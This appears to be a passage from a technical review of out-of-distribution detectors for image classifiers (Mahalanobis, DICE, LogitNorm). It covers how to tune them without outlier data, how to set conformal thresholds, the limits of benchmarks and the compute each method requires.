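| Detector | Left to choose | Tuning data in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, full method | Step size of the pixel shift, one weight per layer | 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the test OOD dataset; in a second experiment, ID images and altered copies of them |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | Nothing | None |
| LogitNorm | τ | Images of Gaussian noise |
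| DICE | p | Images of Gaussian noise |

Müller and Hein's variant of the last-layer score, which scales every feature vector to length one before fitting, also has nothing to tune. Both versions still depend on how the software treats tiny eigenvalues.

For their main results, Lee and colleagues fit the layer weights using labelled outliers of exactly the kind in the test. This is training on outlier data, even though the network's own weights stay the same.

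In their second experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the outliers with altered copies of ID images. They made these copies with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. This requires no outlier data, and they say it maintains performance. The table shows the share of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, first after tuning on real outliers and then on altered copies.

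| Network and ID data | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 94.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 75.8% | 97.1% → 95.5% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% → 62.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% → 41.9% | 90.9% → 70.3% | 90.9% → 56.6% |

Including the two networks trained on SVHN, there are 18 combinations. The result changes by less than five points in 13 of them, and detection drops by 20 to 50 points in the other five. Lee and colleagues also claim that their method tuned on altered copies beats ODIN tuned on real outliers, but it doesn't in three cases, all with SVHN as the OOD data. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN detected 62.7% of the SVHN images and the Mahalanobis method detected 41.9%.

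An altered copy still shows an object from a training class and differs from the original only by a faint pattern in the pixels. Layer weights that detect this pattern may not detect house numbers, which are unaltered photographs of something outside the training classes. Tuning on altered images may also lead to a poor choice of step size. When Sun and Li tuned the Mahalanobis method as a baseline, using 500 ID images and a set of altered images, the search gave a step size of zero for both CIFAR networks, which turned off the pixel shift.

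### What noise can miss

Sun and Li chose p without outlier data by using Gaussian noise instead. From six values between 0.1 and 0.99, they got 0.9 for the CIFAR networks and 0.7 for ImageNet. They say that this method finds a nearly optimal value, and on their test data it did. The best p on ImageNet was 0.5, where FPR95 was only 0.17 points lower than at 0.7. But FPR95 barely changes between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so almost any method of choosing p would have found a nearly optimal value.

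Their list of candidates also leaves out p = 0, which is the plain energy score. Without it, the search cannot show that masking does harm, as it did in seven of the eight cases Guglielmo and Masana tested. Adding zero to the list would take little extra work.

Noise is also an extreme kind of far-OOD data. If a detector catches all of it at every setting, the results give no basis for choosing between settings. Otherwise, they favor the setting that best rejects images without objects, which may work poorly on images of unfamiliar animals. A test on noise would not reveal LogitNorm's weakness on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 or DICE's on ImageNet.

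The noise level is also a parameter to choose. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that performance varied significantly with the noise level, which earlier papers had not discussed. The description "Gaussian noise" can also fit quite different images, depending on the implementation. Sun and Li draw each pixel from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Clipping those values to the range from 0 to 1 turns about two thirds of them into exactly 0 or exactly 1, while feeding them directly into a network that expects standardized inputs leaves them unchanged.

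For LogitNorm, the main difficulty is the amount of training needed to choose τ. Wei and colleagues apparently searched their range in steps of 0.005 after the first value, which means training 11 networks for 200 epochs each. A developer who can train only one network could start from their CIFAR-10 value of 0.04, which is small enough even for a thousand classes but may not be the best value for another dataset.

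Tuning on real outliers can also be unreliable. Mondal and colleagues tuned several recent detectors on different OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark, and the results varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. A developer who tunes on one collection of outliers may therefore end up with settings that suit only that collection.

### Held-out classes as tuning data

Mondal and colleagues propose making outliers out of the training set:

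1. Pick a few classes at random and train a copy of the network on the others.
2. Use images from the omitted classes as outliers, and find the detector settings that best separate them from images of the remaining classes.
3. Repeat with other random choices of classes, and keep the settings that do best on average.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

In their tests, this approach consistently beat noise and altered copies for detectors with many parameters. For detectors with few parameters, all the approaches did about equally well. This probably applies to DICE, because it has a single parameter.

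The number of classes to omit also has to be chosen. Omitting too few leaves the outliers without enough variety, while omitting too many makes the copies differ too much from the original network. Mondal and colleagues choose the number at which the tuned detector does best on fresh samples from the same simulation. This seems doubtful, because changing the number of omitted classes changes the task, and the rule may just select the easiest task.

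The procedure adds a lot of computation for post-hoc methods, which otherwise need no training. LogitNorm requires even more, because it needs a separate network for each combination of τ and omitted classes.

Held-out classes are near-OOD data because they come from the same source as the training images. Mondal and colleagues expect settings that work on these hard cases to work on far-OOD data too, but DICE may be an exception. On the ResNet-50 that Guglielmo and Masana tested, masking improved detection of textures but worsened it on the near-OOD datasets. Tuning on held-out classes might therefore lead to p = 0 for that network and tuning on noise to p = 0.7, and each value would suit a different kind of outlier. A cautious developer could test the mask on both held-out classes and noise, and apply it only if it makes neither result worse.

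### Setting the threshold

Once the settings are fixed, the threshold follows from ID images alone:

1. Set aside ID images that played no part in training the network, fitting the detector or choosing its settings.
2. Score them with the finished detector.
3. Take the 5th percentile of the scores as the threshold, and accept any input that scores at least this much.

A threshold set to flag 5% of training images would flag more than 5% of new ID inputs, because training images tend to score higher than new ones. Images used for tuning may also be unreliable for setting the threshold. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) warns that the results reported for an earlier method may be inflated because the CIFAR validation images were used for both tuning and testing.

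Software packages compute percentiles in slightly different ways, but there is an exact rule. In the form that *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives, it applies to scores that are higher for unusual inputs. For scores that are higher for ID inputs, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n held-out scores, with

$$k = \lfloor 0.05\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

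where the brackets mean rounding down. With n = 1,000, k is 50. The sorted scores divide the number line into 1,001 intervals, and a new ID input is equally likely to fall into any of them. Fifty of the intervals lie below the 50th lowest score, so the chance of flagging the new input is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

This argument holds for any detector, even one whose Gaussians fit badly. It assumes that the held-out inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This is true of a thousand independent photographs from the camera in use, but not of a thousand consecutive video frames, because they may show only a handful of scenes.

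The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets that a developer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true acceptance rate will be somewhat higher or lower. If the scores have no ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k, whose standard deviation is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}$$

With 1,000 inputs, this standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true acceptance rate will usually be between 93.6% and 96.4%. The standard error is about 2 points with 100 inputs and 0.2 with 10,000. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on control systems, gives a similar example. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 96%, there is about a 90% chance that the acceptance rate is between 95% and 97%.

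Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta distribution on real images. They divided about 530,000 extra SVHN images into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold meant to flag 10% of inputs, and measured the percentage it flagged among the remaining images. The 53 results closely matched the Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

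Anyone who must promise an acceptance rate of at least 95% can choose a lower threshold. With 1,000 inputs, using the 39th lowest score instead of the 50th gives 95% confidence that the promise holds. The average acceptance rate rises to 96.1%, but the detector also accepts a few more outliers.

### When to recompute it

A threshold applies to one network, one detector and one source of data. After retraining, the developer has to refit the means and covariance, or the DICE mask, and then score the held-out images again, even if the architecture, loss and accuracy stay the same. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change cross-entropy, so a different random seed could shift every energy score without changing any prediction.

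The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of classes in the data. Suppose the detector accepts 99% of images from most classes but only 75% from one difficult class, which makes up a sixth of the held-out images. It then accepts 95% of the held-out images overall, for a false alarm rate of 5%. If the difficult class grows to half of all inputs, the false alarm rate rises to 13%, although every image still belongs to a known class.

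A person should check the labels of recent images before using them to recompute the threshold, because outliers among them would lower it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recent inputs were outliers and all of them scored below every ID input. A threshold set at the 50th lowest score would then accept every ID input and also the highest-scoring outlier.

Other software can avoid depending on the raw scores by using p-values. With x₁ to xₙ as the held-out inputs, the p-value of a new input is

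$$p\text{-value}(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } x_i \text{ with } S(x_i) \le S(x)}{1+n}$$

Flagging inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05 is equivalent to the threshold rule above, if there are no ties. The cutoff of 0.05 stays the same after retraining, and only the list of held-out scores changes. (The inequality in the formula that Novello and colleagues print points the wrong way for their scores, which are higher for outliers.)

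### Why most alarms are false when outliers are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the threshold is perfectly calibrated. The table is based on 10,000 inputs and an FPR95 of 20.83%, DICE's average on CIFAR-10. If 1% of the inputs are OOD, 79 of the 574 alarms (14%) are correct.

| Share of OOD inputs | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | Correct alarms | Correct alarms if FPR95 were 0% |
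|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 792 | 64% | 69% |
| 1% | 495 | 79 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The last column shows that a better score would help little at this threshold. When 1% of inputs are OOD, five out of six alarms would be false even if the detector caught every outlier, because the threshold fixes the number of false alarms.

Lowering the threshold has more effect. If the detector accepts 99% of ID inputs, it flags 99 of them instead of 495. Even if it then caught only 50 of the 100 outliers, about a third of the alarms would be correct. FPR95 doesn't measure how many outliers the detector would catch at the new threshold, so the developer would have to measure that separately. Setting this threshold also requires more held-out data. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error at 99% is 0.3 points, almost a third of the intended false-alarm rate of 1%.

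A rise in the total number of alarms may not reveal outliers, because error in the threshold could easily cause a rise of the same size. Without any outliers, 10,000 inputs should produce about 500 alarms, 74 fewer than the 574 in the example. But when the threshold is set on 1,000 images, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, or about 70 alarms in 10,000 inputs.

### Checks before use

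The first check is the acceptance rate for each class, measured on ID images that were not used to set the threshold. A detector can accept 95% of images overall and still reject far too many from one class. With Mahalanobis scores, this can happen to a class whose features vary more than the shared covariance allows for, and with DICE, to a class that has lost most of its weights. A low measured rate can also be due to chance when the sample is small. If ten classes each have a true rate of 95% and are tested on 100 images, the chance that at least one has a measured rate of 90% or lower is about one in four. If a low rate persists on more images, a separate threshold for each predicted class may help, provided each class has enough held-out images to set one.

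The next test uses ID images taken with a different camera or in different light. These still count as ID, and Sun and Li note that a classifier should generalize to them. The developer can photograph known objects again or darken, blur and compress existing images, then apply the old threshold. If acceptance falls from 95% to 70%, for example, the detector would flag 30% of ordinary inputs after a change of camera. Classification accuracy on the same images is also worth measuring, because an alarm is useful where the classifier fails, even though a benchmark counts it as an error.

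Held-out classes can stand in for outliers in both tuning and testing, but the two steps must use different classes, and the network must be trained without any of them. Deleting a class's mean or logit after training is much quicker, but the network has already learned features that distinguish that class, so the result would probably overstate detection performance. For CIFAR-10, leaving out trucks gives a hard test because automobiles remain, while leaving out frogs may give an easier one. An evaluation should therefore report results separately for each omitted class and include a test on some far-OOD images.

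A detector that scores well on natural outliers may still be vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) found this even for very strong detectors.

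## How the three methods compare on the same tests

The Mahalanobis method's rank on CIFAR-10 depends on which paper's result is used. Averaged over the OOD datasets in each original paper, FPR95 is 5.7% for Lee and colleagues' full Mahalanobis method on a DenseNet, 15.65% for LogitNorm and 20.83% for DICE. But when Sun and Li ran the Mahalanobis method as a baseline for DICE, also on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 31.42%, which would place it last instead of first.

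Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis method on three OOD datasets and tuned it on images from those same datasets. Zhang and colleagues list Lee's paper among those whose results look too good because the methods were tuned on test samples. Sun and Li used six OOD datasets and tuned the Mahalanobis method on altered ID images instead.

The figures for LogitNorm and DICE are easier to compare. Both papers use the same six OOD datasets, and their MSP baselines are nearly equal, at 49.52% and 48.73% on CIFAR-10 and 79.82% and 80.13% on CIFAR-100. By these figures, LogitNorm leads on CIFAR-10, and DICE leads on CIFAR-100 with 49.72% against 58.49%. But the papers use different networks, which can greatly affect the gap between the methods. In Regmi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, LogitNorm with the MSP has a lower FPR95 than DICE applied to ordinarily trained networks, by between 7 points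 for a DenseNet and 32 for a ResNet-18.

### Mahalanobis and DICE on identical networks

Sun and Li scored the same networks with both detectors, so any difference between the results is not due to the network. The last four rows of the table show the results for each OOD dataset in the ImageNet average.

| Test | Mahalanobis, FPR95 | DICE, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, AUROC | DICE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
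| CIFAR-10, mean | 31.42% | 20.83% | 89.15% | 95.24% |
| CIFAR-100, mean | 55.37% | 49.72% | 82.73% | 87.23% |
| ImageNet, mean | 87.43% | 34.75% | 55.47% | 90.77% |
| iNaturalist | 97.00% | 25.63% | 52.65% | 94.49% |
| SUN | 98.50% | 35.15% | 42.41% | 90.83% |
| Places | 98.40% | 46.49% | 41.79% | 87.48% |
| Textures | 55.80% | 31.72% | 85.01% | 90.30% |

DICE had the best result in every row, but Mahalanobis distance did not do badly on CIFAR. On CIFAR-100 it had a lower FPR95 than the energy score, ODIN or ReAct, although ODIN and ReAct had higher AUROCs. On ImageNet it did worse than guessing on both scene datasets, but on Textures it beat the MSP and came within a point of the energy score's AUROC. A simple coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the failure on scenes.

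The version of the Mahalanobis method used may partly explain this. Tuning on altered images makes sense only for the full method, which has layer weights and a pixel shift, and in Lee and colleagues' own tests such tuning sometimes lowered detection by 20 to 50 points. Layer weights tuned on altered images might also work better on textures than on scenes, but Sun and Li did not test this.

Results also depend on the network. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of near-OOD images for ImageNet, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% for the plain Mahalanobis score on one transformer and 31.3% on another, although the first classifies ImageNet more accurately. They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. On the first network, short vectors get high scores whether the image is ID or OOD. Scaling every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians corrects this and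 improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks.

The best detector can differ even between networks with the same architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes an experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe.

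A ResNet-50 can support a good Mahalanobis score. *MahaVar* reports a mean AUROC of 88.24% for its own detector on a ResNet-50 from PyTorch's model library. Sun and Li's ResNet-50 came from the same library, but the weights may differ because the library has offered more than one set. The *MahaVar* detector scores 1.19 points higher than the Mahalanobis score with scaled features, which must therefore reach about 87%. The two papers use different sets of OOD data, but both include iNaturalist and Textures. Averaged over the ResNet-50 and two transformers, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 84.90% on iNaturalist and 89.14% on Textures. As in Sun and Li's tests, it did better on Textures, but by 4 points instead of 32.

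### Results under the OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues published OpenOOD v1.5 in 2023 to remove such differences. Their protocol fixes the ID test images, the OOD datasets and the tuning images. For the CIFAR networks, the tuning outliers are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs from 20 classes absent from the test. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs that also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. A detector tuned on these images may have an advantage on that test set, even though the images and classes differ.

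The table combines results from later papers that use these datasets. It gives AUROC averaged over six OOD datasets for the CIFAR networks, which are all ResNet-18s, and over five for ImageNet. The Mahalanobis figures come from *MahaVar*, the DICE figures from Guglielmo and Masana, and the MSP and LogitNorm figures from Ding and colleagues. The ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50, except the one for the plain Mahalanobis score.

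| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 89.83% | 78.60% | 81.55% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 88.12% | 66.85% | 80.24% (mean of three networks) |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 90.80% | 82.75% | 87.05% |
| DICE | 82.27% | 79.80% | 83.80% |
| LogitNorm with MSP | 95.27% | 80.51% | 84.77% |

Combining results from different papers is risky, but these papers share baselines that can be used as a check. On the CIFAR networks, the MSP results in *MahaVar* are within 0.11 points of those reported by Ding and colleagues. The energy scores in *MahaVar* agree equally well with those in Guglielmo and Masana's paper.

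On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm leads by more than four points. DICE comes last, almost six points below the plain Mahalanobis score, although Sun and Li found DICE ahead of it on their DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis score is far behind, but scaling the features adds 16 points and puts it first. DICE and LogitNorm are within a point of each other on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, too close to rank them across papers.

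All these figures come from researchers who were proposing a competing detector or loss, so they had no strong reason to get the best results from DICE or LogitNorm. The scaled Mahalanobis score is a partial exception because *MahaVar* builds on it.

Averages over all the datasets also hide the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm beats DICE on both, by 14 points on near-OOD data and 12.5 on far-OOD data. But on CIFAR-100, LogitNorm's advantage over the MSP on an ordinary network comes entirely from far-OOD data.

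The same happens on ImageNet. The near-OOD datasets are NINCO and SSB-Hard, a large set of images from classes outside the 1,000 training classes. The first three rows are for a ResNet-50, and the last three are averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Near-OOD mean | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Far-OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
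| MSP | 72.09% | 79.95% | 76.02% | 88.41% | 82.43% | 84.86% | 85.23% |
| LogitNorm with MSP | 67.50% | 81.73% | 74.62% | 94.57% | 89.30% | 90.75% | 91.54% |
| DICE | 70.13% | 76.01% | 73.07% | 92.54% | 92.04% | 88.28% | 90.95% |
| MSP, three networks | 70.83% | 78.83% | 74.83% | 87.68% | 82.56% | 83.87% | 84.70% |
| Mahalanobis, plain, three networks | 64.46% | 77.99% | 71.23% | 84.90% | 89.14% | 84.70% | 86.25% |
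| Mahalanobis, scaled features, three networks | 71.50% | 85.56% | 78.53% | 95.69% | 93.15% | 92.83% | 93.89% |

LogitNorm and DICE each gain about six points over the MSP on far-OOD data and lose one to three on near-OOD data. LogitNorm's near-OOD loss comes only from SSB-Hard, and it improves slightly on NINCO. The plain Mahalanobis score shows the same pattern against the MSP on its own three networks. Only the version with scaled features improves both averages, by about four points on near-OOD data and nine on far-OOD data.

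### The ranking depends on the network

*A Systematic Analysis* compares 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. It includes both the plain and the scaled Mahalanobis score but neither DICE nor LogitNorm. The networks are VGG-13, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on other data.

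The study ranks the scores in each test instead of averaging them, and identifies a top group made up of the best score and those not significantly different from it. Scaling the features improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but the scaled score rarely reached the top group. On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit most often led on near-OOD data, while other feature-based scores led as the OOD data became less similar to the training classes.

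On ImageNet networks, by contrast, the scaled Mahalanobis score was the best detector in 34% of tests, more than any other method, while the plain score was best in 6%. The OpenOOD table also ranks the scaled score first on ImageNet, but it does the same on CIFAR-100, where the study disagrees. The disagreement may arise because VGG-13 and ResNet-18 produce different features. The study also measures something slightly different, because it leaves out ID images that the network misclassifies and uses a metric that counts classification errors as well as missed outliers.

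If rankings depend on a network's features, measurements of those features might predict which detector to use. The study tested this with eight measures of how tightly a network's classes cluster and how closely its last-layer weights line up with the class means. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 networks chose good shortlists of detectors for ResNet-18 networks, without any OOD data for the ResNet-18 networks. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predictor's.

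### DICE and LogitNorm on transformers

Researchers have tested DICE on transformers, with conflicting results. The LogitNorm experiments described so far, by Wei and colleagues, Regmi and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues, all trained convolutional networks, so how LogitNorm would rank on transformers is unknown.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest test of DICE on transformers. Its OOD dataset consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. One was labelled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. These images are hard to recognise as OOD because the people who first labelled them mistook them for members of a known class. They also come from the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style.

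Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. The table gives FPR95. The first three networks are convolutional and the other five are transformers.

| Network | Energy | DICE | Mahalanobis, plain | Mahalanobis, scaled features | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.8% | 94.4% | 79.7% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
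| ConvNeXtV2-L | 69.9% | 86.1% | 75.6% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 73.4% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.5% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 71.1% | 95.4% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L | 67.2% | 84.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 70.8% | 88.1% | 93.0% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

DICE did worse than the energy score on every network except the ResNet-50, where its AUROC was still lower. On ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-g, its AUROC fell below 50%. Whatever sparsity Rozumnyi and colleagues used was evidently too high for these networks.

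The ViT-B/16 result contradicts Guglielmo and Masana, who found that DICE improved detection on a network with the same architecture. The harder images cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the energy score had an AUROC of 78.3% on them while DICE had 47.3%. The two networks probably had different weights, and the groups may have chosen different values of p. Until someone varies p on several transformers, it is safest to assume that DICE is unreliable on transformers.

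Results for related methods cannot replace the missing ones. SCALE had an FPR95 of 70.8% on the same ViT-B/16, the best result outside the Mahalanobis family. DICE had the worst FPR95 of all 21 methods.

Mahalanobis scores were best on six of the eight networks, always with scaled features. On four of those six, the best version was the relative Mahalanobis score, which also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and subtracts the distance to it. The choice of version can matter more than the choice of method. On DINOv3-7B, FPR95 was 93.0% for the plain score, 74.8% for the plain score with scaled features, and 64.4% for the relative score with scaled features.

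However, the best Mahalanobis score beat the best detector from outside the family by only 1.4 to 2.9 points on the six networks. With 655 images, each detector's figure has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, although testing both detectors on the same images makes their difference somewhat more precise. The best detector for each network still accepted 64.4% to 80.2% of the OOD images. Even these figures are optimistic, because they come from picking the best of 21 detectors on the same test images.

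### Mislabelled test images

Many popular OOD datasets contain images that belong to ID classes, the opposite fault from ImageNet's validation set. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who built NINCO in 2023, inspected 400 images from each of 11 datasets and removed every image containing an ImageNet object. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full datasets with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors on each. ViM, NNGuide and NECO in the table are other post-hoc detectors that use the features.

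| OOD dataset | Images left of 400 | FPR95, full | FPR95, cleaned | Best detector, full | Best detector, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% | ViM | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% | Mahalanobis, scaled | NECO |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% | Mahalanobis, scaled | Mahalanobis, scaled |
| SSB-Hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% | ViM | Energy |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% | Mahalanobis, plain | Mahalanobis, scaled |
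| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% | NNGuide | Mahalanobis, scaled |

Across all 11 datasets, cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, and the best detector changed on seven of them. Some of those changes must be due to chance, since the cleaned samples are small. The standard error for the 153 Places images is more than two percentage points.

The iNaturalist and Places sets in this table are the ones in Sun and Li's ImageNet test. DICE had an FPR95 of 46.49% on Places and 25.63% on iNaturalist, and part of this difference may therefore be because Places contains many more ImageNet objects.

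The Places results suggest that detectors flag most mislabelled images as OOD, perhaps because the ImageNet object is only a small part of the scene. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed 62% of their Places sample. A detector that accepted 95% of such images would have an FPR95 of at least 59% on the full dataset, but the measured figure is 25.3%. Mislabelled images would do less harm if every detector accepted about 95% of them, as it does with ordinary ID images. Every FPR95 would then rise and the gaps would shrink, but the order would stay the same.

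A detector can then gain in the ranking by rejecting unusual ID images. Suppose that 20% of an OOD dataset is mislabelled:

| | Accepts, mislabelled ID images | Accepts, real OOD images | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 20% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35% |
| Detector B | 60% | 25% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 25% = 32% |

Detector B appears better, although it accepts more real outliers and rejects more known objects.

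Errors in the ID test set also affect the threshold, which is set to reject 5% of the ID images. The 655 OOD photographs make up 1.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so a detector that correctly flagged all of them would use more than a quarter of its allowed rejections. It would need a lower threshold than on clean data, and would accept more outliers from other datasets.

### Whether a ranking carries over to new data

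Results from even a clean benchmark may not apply to images that look very different. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested detectors on CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The tests used the same frozen network on ordinary photographs and on microscope images of colorectal tissue, with some tissue types as ID and others as OOD. The table gives AUROC for three of the nine detectors tested.

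| Detector | Photographs, mean of four OOD sets | Tissue (NCT-CRC) | Tissue, other scanners (CRC-VAL) | Tissue, unrelated source (GCHTID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6% | 29.9% | 34.9% | 40.5% |
| Energy | 98.9% | 43.6% | 67.7% | 51.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.4% | 79.6% | 70.8% | 53.5% |

The energy score was the best detector on photographs but worse than guessing on the first tissue dataset. The Mahalanobis score was average on photographs but the best of the nine detectors on the first two tissue datasets. Each test used 250 ID and 250 OOD images, so an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is too imprecise to show which of the two scores did better on the third tissue dataset, where neither was much use.

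The reversal may be larger with CLIP than with an ordinary classifier. CLIP's MSP and energy score depend on how well its text network represents the names of tissue types, whereas the Mahalanobis score uses only the image features. An ordinary classifier trained on tissue would have learned its own logits for those classes. However, Wisell and Sekeh reported the same pattern on four other networks of CLIP's kind, including one specialized for biomedical images. They did not test DICE or LogitNorm, so it is still unknown how the rankings of those two methods carry over to such data.

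Their remedy is to measure each detector on labelled ID and OOD images from the new setting. A detector with an AUROC of A on this sample gets the weight

$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

so any detector no better than chance drops out. Three language models then decide which detectors to run and combine their scores. On the first tissue dataset this had an AUROC of 76.3%, while choosing detectors at random with the same weights had 76.6%, so the language models' choices added nothing. The weights did the work, and they require example outliers, which a developer who works without outlier data does not have.

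### What each method requires

The Mahalanobis score needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which a developer computes only once. Sun and Li say the score requires heavy computation because of this inverse, but for 2,048 features, computing it takes on the order of 10 billion multiplications, about as many as classifying a few images with a ResNet-50. After that, the method needs only storage and a small calculation for each input.

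The table uses the sizes for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The storage figures are for 32-bit numbers, and the test-time figures exclude the forward pass that classification already needs. Every method also needs held-out ID images to set the threshold.

| | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, full method | DICE | LogitNorm with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No | No | No | Yes |
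| Labelled training data | Yes, for the class means | Yes, for the class means at every layer | No, unlabelled ID images are enough | Yes, for training |
| Stored statistics | Class means and one matrix, about 25 MB | Class means and a matrix for every layer | A masked copy of the last layer, about 8 MB | None |
| Extra cost per image | About 6 million multiplications | Up to one backward and one forward pass per layer | About 2 million multiplications | Almost none |
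| Parameters to choose | None, apart from the treatment of tiny eigenvalues | Step size and one weight per layer | Sparsity p | Temperature τ, with a training run for each value tried |
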